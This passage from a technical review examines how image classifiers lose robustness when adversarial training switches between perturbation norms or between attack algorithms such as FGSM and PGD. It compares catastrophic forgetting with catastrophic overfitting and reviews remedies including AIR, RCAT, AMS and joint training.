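Most of the 31.7-point loss also seems to have been avoidable. When Croce and Hein trained the same starting network for three epochs with E-AT, their method of mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 batches, it finished at 54.3% against ℓ∞ and 58.3% against ℓ1. Compared with training on ℓ1 alone, ℓ∞ accuracy was about 20 points higher and ℓ1 accuracy about 12 points lower. Which result is better depends on which attacks matter, but E-AT is better for union accuracy, reaching 51.2%, while the network trained on ℓ1 alone cannot exceed 33.9%.

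Even so, the switch to ℓ1 may have made the network harder to fool overall, despite the large amount of forgetting. Union accuracy was 8.1% before the switch, limited by the ℓ1 attack, and probably close to 33.9% afterwards. That estimate assumes that union accuracy ended about equal to ℓ∞ accuracy, as it did in the networks that Croce and Hein trained from scratch against ℓ1 alone.

Switches to or from ℓ2 did less harm to the old robustness. Going from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 18.2 points, and going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 8.2 points. The switch from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ also cut ℓ1 accuracy from 34.6% to 11.4%. The network had never trained against ℓ1 attacks, so this robustness was a by-product of its ℓ2 training, and it mostly disappeared when that training stopped. A tester who checks only the attacks used in earlier phases would miss such losses.

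No ℓ1-trained network of this size was available, so the reverse of the main switch, from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, was tested on the much smaller ResNet-18. Its ℓ1 accuracy fell by 34.9 points after three epochs of ℓ∞ training. When the same network was switched from ℓ1 to ℓ2 instead, its ℓ1 accuracy fell by 20.6 points.

The pattern extends to larger images and a different architecture. Croce and Hein started with XCiT-S, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), trained against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They used limits of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. One epoch on ℓ1 raised ℓ1 accuracy from 2.7% to 33.9% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.7% to 25.2%. Part of that drop comes from lower accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 72.8% to 65.8%. But even among images the network classified correctly without an attack, the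 share it also classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 57% to 38%. One epoch on ℓ2 reduced ℓ∞ accuracy less, to 35.9%.

### Why ℓ2 accuracy rises during an ℓ1 switch

The large network lost nearly half its ℓ∞ accuracy, but its ℓ2 accuracy rose from 66.9% to 74.7%, even though the new training used no ℓ2 attacks. XCiT-S's ℓ2 accuracy rose less, from 45.3% to 47.1%. These gains come from how the perturbation sets overlap.

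On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sets together contain every ℓ2 change of size up to about 0.22, less than half the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Larger ℓ2 changes can still be mixtures of changes from the two sets, combining large changes to a few pixels with small changes to many. Croce and Hein show that such mixtures (formally, the convex hull of the two sets) cover every ℓ2 change up to about 0.62. A linear classifier that resists both sets also resists any mixture of them, because the effect of a mixture is an average of the effects of its parts.

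A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let a linear classifier have weights $w_i$, and let $m$ be the amount by which its score would have to move before its decision changed. The largest shift that an ℓ∞ attack can cause is $\varepsilon_\infty \sum|w_i|$, and for an ℓ1 attack it is $\varepsilon_1 \max|w_i|$. For an ℓ2 attack it is $\varepsilon_2\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. If the classifier resists the first two, then

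$$\sum w_i^2 \;\le\; \max|w_i| \cdot \sum|w_i| \;<\; \frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

and it resists every ℓ2 change of size up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$, which is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61.

The middle expression also suggests what happens during the switch. Training against ℓ∞ keeps the sum of the weights' sizes small but lets individual weights grow, and an ℓ1 attacker exploits those large weights. Training against ℓ1 shrinks the largest weights but lets the sum rise. Resistance to ℓ2 depends on the product of the largest weight and the sum, so it can improve if the largest weight shrinks by a greater factor than the sum grows.

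Two results suggest that the argument also holds for deep networks, even though they are not linear. Croce and Hein trained several ResNet-18s with E-AT, using pairs of limits that ranged from 16/255 for ℓ∞ and 6 for ℓ1 to 4/255 and 24, with their product held constant. The size of the ℓ2 changes fully contained in the two sets varied from 0.13 to 0.44, yet the networks were about equally robust to ℓ2 attacks, as the mixture argument predicts. The ResNet-18 that moved from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ also fits the argument. Because it kept some ℓ1 robustness while gaining ℓ∞ robustness, it reached 66.6% against the intermediate ℓ2 attack, compared with 64.9% for a network trained from scratch on ℓ1 alone and 59.7% for one trained on ℓ∞ alone.

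### How much of the old robustness remains

That network ended with 25.4% accuracy under ℓ1 attack, compared with 6.3% for the same design trained only on ℓ∞. Its lead over the ℓ∞-only network fell from 54.0 points before the switch to 19.1 points afterwards, about 35% of the original lead.

The same comparison is possible for other switches where Croce and Hein also tested a network of the same design trained only on the later attack.

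| Network | Switch | Old attack, before (%) | Old attack, after (%) | Trained on new attack only (%) | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 to ℓ∞ | 60.3 | 25.4 | 6.3 | 35% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 to ℓ2 | 60.3 | 39.7 | 25.3 | 41% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ to ℓ2 | 65.6 | 47.4 | 43.1 | 19% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 to ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 45% |
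| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ∞ to ℓ2 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 10% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ2 to ℓ∞ | 40.5 | 40.1 | 17.7 | 98% |

The shares are approximate. Croce and Hein tested the large CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, which matters because the leads are only a few points. The ImageNet ℓ2 network was also trained with a looser limit (3) than was used for fine-tuning and testing (2), so it is an imperfect control for the ℓ∞-to-ℓ2 switch.

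The most surprising result is in the last row, where the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 lost almost none of its ℓ2 robustness after one epoch on ℓ∞. Its 31.5% accuracy against ℓ∞ was also higher than the 29.8% of the network trained only on ℓ∞. The ℓ∞-only network's accuracy against ℓ2 was therefore low (17.7%) because it had never learned to resist ℓ2 attacks, not because ℓ∞ robustness requires weakness against ℓ2. When the same architecture was trained on ℓ∞ and then ℓ2, it ended with 25.5% against ℓ∞ and 41.5% against ℓ2, so the order changed accuracy by 6 points against ℓ∞ and hardly at all against ℓ2.

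For the main switch, from ℓ∞ to ℓ1, there is no network of the same design trained only on ℓ1 to compare against. The two large networks that finished on ℓ1 can be compared with each other instead, since one started from ℓ∞ and the other from ℓ2. Their ℓ∞ accuracies were 22.5 points apart before the switch and 4.7 points after. On ImageNet, the two ResNet-50s that finished on ℓ1 started at 29.8% and 25.0% against ℓ∞, and both fell to exactly 18.0% after one epoch. Training on ℓ1 seems to erase most of what distinguishes an ℓ∞-trained network from an ℓ2-trained one, and all of it on ImageNet.

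The brevity of the phases may explain why something usually remains. With 1,200 to 2,300 updates and a shrinking learning rate on CIFAR-10, the weights may not have had time to move far, and longer training on the new attack might bring the network closer to one that never saw the old attack. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, used ten epochs per switch on a medium-sized WideResNet and looked at what lies between the old weights and the new. They averaged the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

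$$\theta_w = w\,\theta_{\infty} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\infty\to 1}$$

As $w$ goes from 1 to 0, ℓ∞ accuracy falls gradually and ℓ1 accuracy rises, with no collapse in between. A trainer who has saved the old weights can therefore undo part of the forgetting by averaging them with the new ones, without further training. The best average reached a union accuracy of 42.0%, against 47.2% for joint training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, so the averages overstate the trade-off between resisting one attack and resisting the other.

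### Weather, texture and distortion attacks

The ℓp attack types are similar to one another compared with the range of changes an attacker might make to an image. Wang and colleagues include semantic attacks, which imitate visible changes such as snow, blur, wood grain or elastic stretching. Their main experiments cover 21 attack types, 18 of them semantic. They first ran a smaller test of forgetting, in which they trained an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 from Croce and Hein for three more epochs on each attack and recorded how its accuracy changed under all of them.

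The result is a matrix with one row for each attack used in training and one column for each attack used in testing. Its entries sum to −0.355 when accuracies are measured from 0 to 1. In a larger, eleven-attack matrix, the entries for the seven attacks from ℓ∞ to snow have the same sum, and all the entries together sum to −1.578.

These totals have to be read differently depending on whether every run started from the same network. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as sequential, and their results confirm that each phase continued from the one before. Training on wood grain lowered ℓ1 accuracy by 30.1 points, which would have been impossible from the original network, whose ℓ1 accuracy was only about 7.7% by Croce and Hein's measurements. The drop is possible if the changes are added up in the order the matrix lists them.

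| Phase | Change in ℓ∞ accuracy (points) | Change in ℓ1 accuracy (points) | Implied ℓ1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 7.7 |
| ℓ∞ | +5.8 | +4.1 | 11.8 |
| ℓ2 | −10.5 | +14.2 | 26.0 |
| ℓ1 | +3.7 | +19.2 | 45.2 |
| wood | −21.2 | −30.1 | 15.1 |
| elastic | −5.2 | −8.1 | 7.0 |
| pixel | −6.9 | −1.7 | 5.3 |
| snow | −1.1 | +1.0 | 6.3 |

The implied 26.0% after the ℓ2 phase is also close to the 25.3% that Croce and Hein report for a ResNet-18 trained only on ℓ2.

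Read as a chain, the total of −0.355 means that after a phase of training on each of the seven attacks, the network was on average 5.1 points less accurate under them than before it had trained on any. Over eleven attacks, the average loss was 14.3 points. By the end of the snow phase, the network's ℓ1 accuracy had lost all its gains from the first three phases and was slightly below its starting level.

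Wang and colleagues observe that ℓp training tends to help against semantic attacks, while most semantic training harms ℓp robustness. The three ℓp phases improved accuracy against the four semantic attacks in 8 of 12 pairings, and the average change across all 12 was a gain of 3.4 points. The four semantic phases lowered accuracy against the ℓp attacks in 11 of 12 pairings, by an average of 9.7 points. The wood-grain phase accounts for 70% of that loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the conflict to natural-looking corruptions being mostly incompatible with ℓp limits.

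The order of the phases could also explain the result. The ℓp phases came first, so the wood-grain phase began when the network's ℓ1 accuracy was at its highest and had the most room to fall. The opposite effect appears later in the eleven-attack version. Training on Gabor noise, a striped texture, raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 26.1 points, and Wang and colleagues cite Gabor training as an example of broad positive transfer. But ℓ∞ accuracy had by then fallen 35.4 points below its starting level, so some of the gain may be recovery that many other attacks would have produced. Separating the effect of the attack from the effect of its place in the chain would require restarting every phase from the same network or shuffling the order.

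Some entries in the matrix also suggest that three epochs were too few for stable results. Training on the pixel attack lowered accuracy against the same attack by 5.7 points, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of unstable early training. The ℓ1 phase raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.7 points, whereas all six of Croce and Hein's switches to ℓ1 lowered it, by 7 to 32 points. The matrix is therefore better as evidence that a chain of short phases leaves a network worse off overall than as evidence of how training on one attack affects accuracy against another.

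The evidence for asymmetry is stronger in the ℓp results, because each switch there starts from a known network. The large network forgot more than twice as much when switched from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 as when switched from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Ordinary transfer accounts for part of this. Training on ℓ∞ alone already gives 66.9% against ℓ2, while training on ℓ2 alone gives only 43.1% against ℓ∞, so the network that leaves ℓ∞ can lose more of its original robustness.

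### When the old attack comes back

Croce and Hein changed the attack only once, and Wang and colleagues trained on a chain of attacks without returning to an earlier one. Neither experiment shows whether a second phase on the old attack would restore the lost accuracy, or how much of the new robustness would be lost. The first switch suggests that recovery could be quick, since the ResNet-18 that moved from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ came within four points of the ℓ∞ accuracy of full training from scratch in three epochs. But if each return undid the previous phase's gains to the same extent, the network would swing between resisting one attack and resisting the other for as long as the alternation lasted. Repeated cycles make these swings smaller in the linear models with a shared solution, but a single switch does not show whether later swings would shrink, stay the same or grow in these networks.

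## Switching the attack algorithm while the perturbation limit stays the same

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, mostly kept the same perturbation set and changed the algorithm that searches it, whereas the single-switch experiments changed the set itself. When Zhou and Hua trained networks against PGD and then against FGSM, final accuracy against PGD was 2.56% on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST and 17.14% on CIFAR-10. They interpret this as catastrophic forgetting of the earlier attack.

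The loss of robustness may not be forgetting, since catastrophic overfitting could cause it even without an earlier training phase. A trade-off between robustness to different perturbation sets cannot explain the loss, because FGSM and PGD search the same ℓ∞ set.

### No attack, FGSM and PGD in six orders

Zhou and Hua treat each attack as a task that the network learns in turn, and count training on unaltered images ("none") as a task too. For MNIST they used a small convolutional network, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and 40 PGD steps. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) they used WideResNets, a limit of 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255. Each cell below gives the accuracy (%) on the first task and then on the second, measured after both phases of plain adversarial training.

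| Order of training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, then FGSM | 95.18 / 98.55 | 70.60 / 49.30 | 42.27 / 20.67 |
| FGSM, then none | 83.97 / 98.86 | 34.90 / 83.83 | 25.98 / 50.26 |
| none, then PGD | 94.22 / 90.01 | 71.09 / 45.52 | 40.58 / 17.31 |
| PGD, then none | 3.72 / 98.59 | 15.19 / 83.59 | 20.21 / 47.47 |
| FGSM, then PGD | 96.48 / 94.71 | 34.90 / 35.21 | 24.08 / 19.03 |
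| PGD, then FGSM | 2.56 / 96.96 | 17.14 / 60.24 | 20.89 / 30.47 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy on the old task falls most when training moves from PGD to an easier task. Three-phase sequences follow the same pattern. When training went from PGD to FGSM to unaltered images, final PGD accuracy on MNIST was 2.66%, but in the reverse order all three accuracies stayed above 95%. Zhou and Hua suggest that the network adapts to an easy attack so readily that it overfits and gets stuck in a poor solution.

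The CIFAR-100 results do not fit the paper's claim that plain adversarial training always causes catastrophic forgetting. After the switch to FGSM, PGD accuracy was 20.89%, close to the 21.45% from joint training and higher than the 19.03% of the network that finished on PGD.

### One set, one robust accuracy

Let $R_S(\theta)$ be a network's accuracy under a complete search of the perturbation set $S$. Every image that FGSM or PGD produces is in that set, so

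$$R_S(\theta) \le \min\big(R_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\; R_{\text{PGD}}(\theta)\big)$$

Both measured accuracies therefore estimate the same quantity, and both can be too high. On CIFAR-10, the network that finished training on FGSM is robust on at most 17.14% of images, even though its accuracy against FGSM is 60.24%.

Even 17.14% is probably far too high. In the supplementary material to *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua used AutoAttack to test a network trained on PGD and then FGSM. Its accuracy was 0.17%, compared with 34.71% for a network trained on PGD alone. A network trained on PGD and then unaltered images scored 0.08%. Zhou and Hua do not name the dataset, but the figures fit CIFAR-10. Given these results, their ten-step PGD test must have missed many harmful changes. It may also have overstated the robustness of the CIFAR-100 network that kept 20.21% PGD accuracy after a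 final phase on unaltered images, since nothing in that phase protects robustness. That makes the good CIFAR-100 result after FGSM less reliable too.

The opposite switch, from FGSM to PGD, gave a puzzling result on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The network ended with 14.04% accuracy against FGSM and 26.67% against PGD. If both tests used the same perturbation limit, PGD missed harmful changes that FGSM found in one step. Forgetting cannot easily explain this, because a network can't resist every change within the limit while failing against one of them.

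### How catastrophic overfitting unfolds

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) coined the term catastrophic overfitting and reported that PGD accuracy drops to 0% even on the training images. The network overfits to the weaker attack algorithm, which is different from memorizing the training data.

Two studies followed the collapse closely on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 variant from scratch with FGSM and saw it collapse around epoch 13. They then restarted from epoch 12 and tested the network batch by batch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a similar network every 100 batches and saw it collapse between epochs 19 and 21 with three different random seeds. Together, their measurements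 give this sequence:

1. At first, FGSM is a good substitute for PGD. In Pan's run, the two attacks changed images in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), and training on FGSM alone gave about 44% accuracy against PGD.
2. The directions then separate. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, before PGD accuracy dropped.
3. Robustness collapses. Within 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, PGD accuracy reached zero within about two epochs of the restart.
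4. FGSM stops finding harmful changes, so the trainer is in effect training on unaltered images.
5. Small changes become more harmful than large ones. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's network, a change one-fifth the length of the FGSM step now fooled the network most often.

Suppose, for example, that at a fraction t of the way along the FGSM step, the correct class's score exceeds the highest wrong-class score by 1 − 6t(1 − t). This lead is 1 at both ends, so the network classifies both the original image and the FGSM image correctly. Halfway along, the lead is −0.5, so the network misclassifies the image there. An attack that moves in quarter steps fools the network on its first step, where the lead is −0.125, but FGSM misses these errors because it takes the full step at once.

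After robustness collapses, the training loss does little to push the weights back. Pan interpolated between a running average of the weights, which was still robust, and the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but PGD accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its value. As in forgetting, the weights drift in a direction that the current objective does not penalize. Here, though, the objective is supposed to cover the whole perturbation set and fails only because FGSM searches that set badly.

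The root cause is less settled than the sequence of events. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli called it unclear in 2021, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the narrow range of directions that a single step explores.

### Forgetting or overfitting?

Catastrophic overfitting shows up as high FGSM accuracy combined with very low PGD accuracy. Zhou and Hua's CIFAR-10 network shows this pattern after training on PGD and then FGSM. Its FGSM accuracy was 10 points higher than under joint training, and its PGD accuracy was 25 points lower. The gap between the two accuracies was 43 points, compared with 7 under joint training. On MNIST the gap was 94 points, compared with about 2. Pan also found that accuracy was 86% under three-step PGD but that ten steps broke the network, so the difference between 17.14% under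 ten-step PGD and 0.17% under AutoAttack also fits a collapsed network.

To separate the two explanations, one could train a model on FGSM without the PGD phase, using the same settings and number of updates, and then test it with PGD. If its PGD accuracy is also near zero, FGSM training alone is enough to produce the collapse. If its accuracy is near 40%, the collapse depends on something about the switch.

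Zhou and Hua trained nearly the right network, first on unaltered images and then on FGSM, but they report only its accuracy on those two tasks. Its FGSM accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.30%, which is close to that of joint training and not inflated as in a typical collapse. This is weak evidence that FGSM does not always collapse with their settings. One run would not settle this, because the collapse is partly random. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an FGSM control with random starting points collapsed on one of three seeds.

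A second control would keep the PGD phase and follow it with a single-step method that does not collapse. *SORA* (2026) describes several candidates, including FGSM from a random starting point and versions with larger random noise. If the network forgets PGD simply because training no longer uses it, accuracy against PGD should still fall. If that accuracy holds, the collapse of plain FGSM caused the forgetting.

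The closest published experiment supports the second outcome. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, trained a Swin transformer, an adversarially pretrained image classifier, for 40 more epochs on Caltech256, a different photo dataset. With a limit of 8/255, training with plain FGSM gave a peak accuracy against PGD only 0.3 points lower than training with PGD did. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at the same limit ended near zero. Catastrophic overfitting became a serious problem for the pretrained network only at 16/255, where FGSM training finished 10 points behind PGD training.

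So a robust network can switch to FGSM training and stay robust. But Zhao and Bagchi changed the data at the same time, and their two networks had different designs, so the comparison does not show why the first one stayed robust. The size of the weight updates may matter. Zhou and Hua used a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the same rate Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used at the start of training from scratch. A rate that high could move the weights far from their values at the end of the PGD phase.

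On present evidence, catastrophic overfitting is a more likely explanation for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results than ordinary forgetting. It is unknown whether the starting point made this overfitting more or less likely. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A trainer needs to bring back the old attack to fix ordinary forgetting, but can also use a better single-step method against catastrophic overfitting. Bringing back PGD may work in both cases. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe an earlier method that switches to PGD when it detects a collapse and returns to FGSM once the network has recovered.

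### A limit ten times larger

Zhou and Hua also kept PGD and changed its perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, using 8/255 for the weak attack and 80/255 for the strong one. This changes the perturbation set, but the larger set contains the smaller one, so full resistance to the strong attack would guarantee resistance to the weak one.

| Training | Weak attack (%) | Strong attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| weak, then strong | 36.59 | 39.35 |
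| strong, then weak | 42.56 | 10.89 |
| joint | 37.03 | 36.57 |

The fall to 10.89% is in the expected direction, since training at 8/255 includes no larger perturbations. Without a network trained only on the weak attack for comparison, we cannot tell whether the 10.89% is left over from the first phase.

The first row is harder to accept because the network did better against the strong attack than against the weak one. Accuracy under a complete search cannot rise when the set of allowed perturbations grows, so the strong search was evidently incomplete. If Zhou and Hua kept their usual ten steps of 2/255, each search could move at most 20/255 from its starting point, a quarter of the limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about two PGD settings than about robustness to changes of up to 80/255.

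### AIR: learning from the previous network

Zhou and Hua's remedy is Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR). Despite the name, it does not replay earlier attacks. It keeps a copy of the network from before the switch and trains the new network to imitate it on altered versions of the new attack's images, a technique called distillation. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{AIR}} = L_{\text{AT}} + \lambda_{SD}\,(L_{IR} + L_{AR}) + \lambda_{Reg}\,L_{Reg}$$

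where the two λ's set the weight of the added terms:

- $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss on the new attack.
- $L_{IR}$ (isotropic replay) adds random noise to each attacked image, then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it. The loss is the difference between the old and new networks' predictions on the result. The noise is meant to break up the pattern of the new attack while leaving the object recognizable.
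- $L_{AR}$ (anisotropic replay) blends two attacked images, with between 30% and 70% of each, and again compares the two networks' predictions. The old network labels the blend directly, because averaging its labels for the two separate images sometimes made training collapse.
- $L_{Reg}$ compares the new network's own predictions on an attacked image and on its noisy version, while randomly switching off parts of the network.

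All three comparisons use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

Zhou and Hua compared AIR with three older methods. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Feature extraction freezes everything except the final layer. Less-forgetting learning (LFL) penalizes changes in the network's internal features. The table gives accuracy (%) against PGD, then against FGSM, for models trained on PGD first and FGSM second.

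| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain adversarial training | 2.56 / 96.96 | 17.14 / 60.24 | 20.89 / 30.47 |
| EWC | 94.77 / 96.90 | 24.44 / 45.18 | 20.16 / 24.32 |
| feature extraction | 95.23 / 97.93 | 42.51 / 44.54 | 19.54 / 24.08 |
| LFL | 25.05 / 98.40 | 24.18 / 46.71 | 19.19 / 23.85 |
| AIR | 96.25 / 97.93 | 43.00 / 52.26 | 23.40 / 27.51 |
| joint training | 94.29 / 96.72 | 42.56 / 49.81 | 21.45 / 35.27 |

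AIR has the highest PGD accuracy in every column, and under AutoAttack it has an accuracy of 29.33%, compared with 0.17% for plain training. It also beats joint training on both attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so joint training is not a true upper limit. Because both attacks search the same perturbation set, training on PGD alone is a more natural reference, and AIR is about five points below it under AutoAttack.

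The most informative comparison is feature extraction, which came within half a point of AIR's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 just by leaving most of the network unchanged. Zhao and Bagchi likewise found that FGSM never caused catastrophic overfitting when they trained only the last layer, even with a perturbation limit of 32/255. Both results suggest that features learned against PGD stay useful against FGSM, and that FGSM training does damage by changing them.

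AIR does not always win:

- When CIFAR-10 training went from FGSM to unaltered images, AIR kept 42.32% FGSM accuracy, less than feature extraction (45.27%), EWC (43.85%) and LFL (42.77%).
- After PGD, FGSM and then unaltered images, feature extraction was better than AIR against both attacks, with 44.42% against PGD and 53.63% against FGSM, compared with 42.35% and 52.44%. AIR was three points better on unaltered images.
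- On CIFAR-100, LFL kept 37.48% FGSM accuracy after a switch to unaltered images, ten points more than AIR.
- Joint training on unaltered and FGSM images reached 35.88% against FGSM on CIFAR-100. AIR reached 24.32% after learning the two in turn, and was also worse on unaltered images.

Feature extraction fails badly when training starts with unaltered images and then moves to PGD. On MNIST, it reached only 11.35% accuracy against PGD, about the same as guessing, because the frozen features were not robust.

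It is unclear whether AIR preserves what the network learned from PGD or only stops FGSM training from collapsing. Two of its terms train the network to keep its predictions stable when an image changes slightly, and Zhou and Hua suggest that AIR may add stronger smoothness constraints. Pan uses a related idea for single-step training with no earlier phase, penalizing differences between predictions on original and attacked images. Half of those CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed without a further safeguard. Zhou and Hua removed AIR's parts one at a time and report that each contributes to PGD accuracy. A more direct test would be to train on FGSM with only $L_{Reg}$ and no old network to imitate.

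### Can the trainer bring back the old attack?

AIR makes the most sense when earlier attacks are unavailable. Zhou and Hua argue that privacy rules or legal restrictions may prevent access to old attack data, and that retraining on every attack takes more computation as the number of attacks grows.

The first argument is weak for their main experiments. PGD is a short, public algorithm, and all the phases use the same training images, so the trainer can run PGD again at any time. Stored PGD examples would be less useful than new ones because they target old weights. In their definition of the problem, the trainer also knows which attack is in use. The premise is more realistic if the trainer has only a collection of attacked inputs without the procedure that made them, or if the original images are gone.

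The argument about computation is stronger, but for two attacks the extra computation can be small. Ten-step PGD needs 11 gradient computations per batch, ten to build the attack and one to update the weights, while FGSM needs two. Using PGD on one batch in ten would raise the average from 2 to 2.9, or 45%. AIR also adds computation, since both networks have to process the noisy and blended images. A useful baseline would therefore be FGSM training with occasional PGD batches, using the same amount of computation as AIR.

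The premise fits some of the supplementary experiments better. Zhou and Hua paired PGD with stronger or slower algorithms, including AutoAttack, but generated the examples for those algorithms in advance or on a separate network. After training with PGD and then on stored AutoAttack examples, the network had 16.84% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10. The stored examples don't adapt as the network changes, so this second phase is closer to training on noisy photographs than to adversarial training, and a loss of PGD robustness is unsurprising.

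### Forgetting when the attack never changes

Even a single attack algorithm produces different images as the network's weights change. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, asked whether a network forgets how to classify the earlier images during ordinary adversarial training. They divided training into five equal stages and, in each, saved attacked images that the network classified correctly, so accuracy on the saved images started at 100%. They then tested the finished network on these images.

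| Dataset (ℓ∞ attack) | Stage 1 (%) | Stage 2 (%) | Stage 3 (%) | Stage 4 (%) | Stage 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.36 | 91.43 | 89.21 | 90.65 | 90.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.74 | 87.87 | 88.33 | 89.25 | 89.35 |
| TinyImageNet | 58.98 | 81.53 | 80.70 | 81.05 | 75.83 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss that Wang and Ding call forgetting hardly depends on which stage the images come from. The network misclassifies about 12% of images from the first stage and 10% of those from the last. If later training steadily erased earlier learning, the error rate should be much higher for first-stage images. A simpler reading is that the network's predictions on borderline images keep changing, and a test that starts with only correctly classified images can record only changes from correct to incorrect. The first-stage results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are better evidence of a loss that grows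 with time.

In a second experiment, they trained a new network on the saved sets one after another, each to convergence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first set fell from 93.30% to 42.24%. This is forgetting in the usual sense, but ordinary adversarial training never stays on one fixed set of attacked images for that long.

The proposed remedy, AMS, saves a copy of the network every 20 epochs and trains the current one to imitate all the copies, giving more weight to those that assign higher probability to the correct answer. It raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.70% to 51.63%. Basic replay of stored examples reached only 47.81%, and EWC reached 49.53%. AMS also nearly removed the usual decline in robust accuracy late in training, so its benefit may come more from steadier training than from remembering particular examples.

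A model update can reduce robustness on some images even when it improves average robustness. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call an image a robustness negative flip if an attack fails on it before an update but succeeds afterwards. They recompute the attack for each model. Among seven published CIFAR-10 models, replacing one with a more robust one caused negative flips on about 2 to 6% of test images.

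In one such update, robust error fell from 41.55% to 40.65% even though 6.30% of images became vulnerable, so about 7.2% must have become robust. The newly vulnerable images were about 11% of the images on which the old model had resisted attack, similar to the 10% that Wang and Ding's network missed on CIFAR-10. The two tests are not equivalent, but the similarity is a reason for caution, because Angioni and colleagues compared separately trained models with no shared weights. They also distinguish the problem from continual learning. Measuring forgetting as the drop in robust accuracy would give a negative value here and hide the images that became vulnerable.

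Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the newer model and fine-tunes it on attacked images x′ with the loss

$$\gamma\,L(f(x'),y) + \alpha\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{new}}(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{old}}(x')\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big)$$

Here $D$ is half the squared distance between two models' logits, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{old}}$ is 1 if the old model classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise. The model is trained to match the newer model's logits on every image, and the old model's logits only on images the old model classified correctly under attack. Compared with replacing the model, RCAT reduced newly exposed images by an average of 0.66 percentage points and robust error by 1.61 points across four ImageNet updates. On CIFAR-10 it reduced newly exposed images by only 0.18 points, well within the sampling error of about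 0.5 points for a single update, and robust error rose by 0.29 points.

On CIFAR-10, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned already robust models for 12 epochs with single-step FGSM from random starting points, at a learning rate of 0.001, and tested them with a 50-step attack. The average change was 0.29 points, far smaller than the collapse Zhou and Hua found. Training the models to imitate two robust models may have helped, as may the random starts or the learning rate, which was a hundredth of Zhou and Hua's.

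## Joint training: every attack in every batch

A network loses robustness to an earlier attack when training stops including it. The most direct remedy is joint training, which generates every attack for every batch. Any remaining gap between a jointly trained network and networks trained on a single attack must come from a trade-off or from a poor way of combining the attacks.

### AVG and MAX

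Tramèr and Boneh introduced the two standard ways to combine n attacks. AVG minimizes the mean of the losses under all the attacks, and MAX minimizes the largest of them:

$$\text{AVG:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

$$\text{MAX:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

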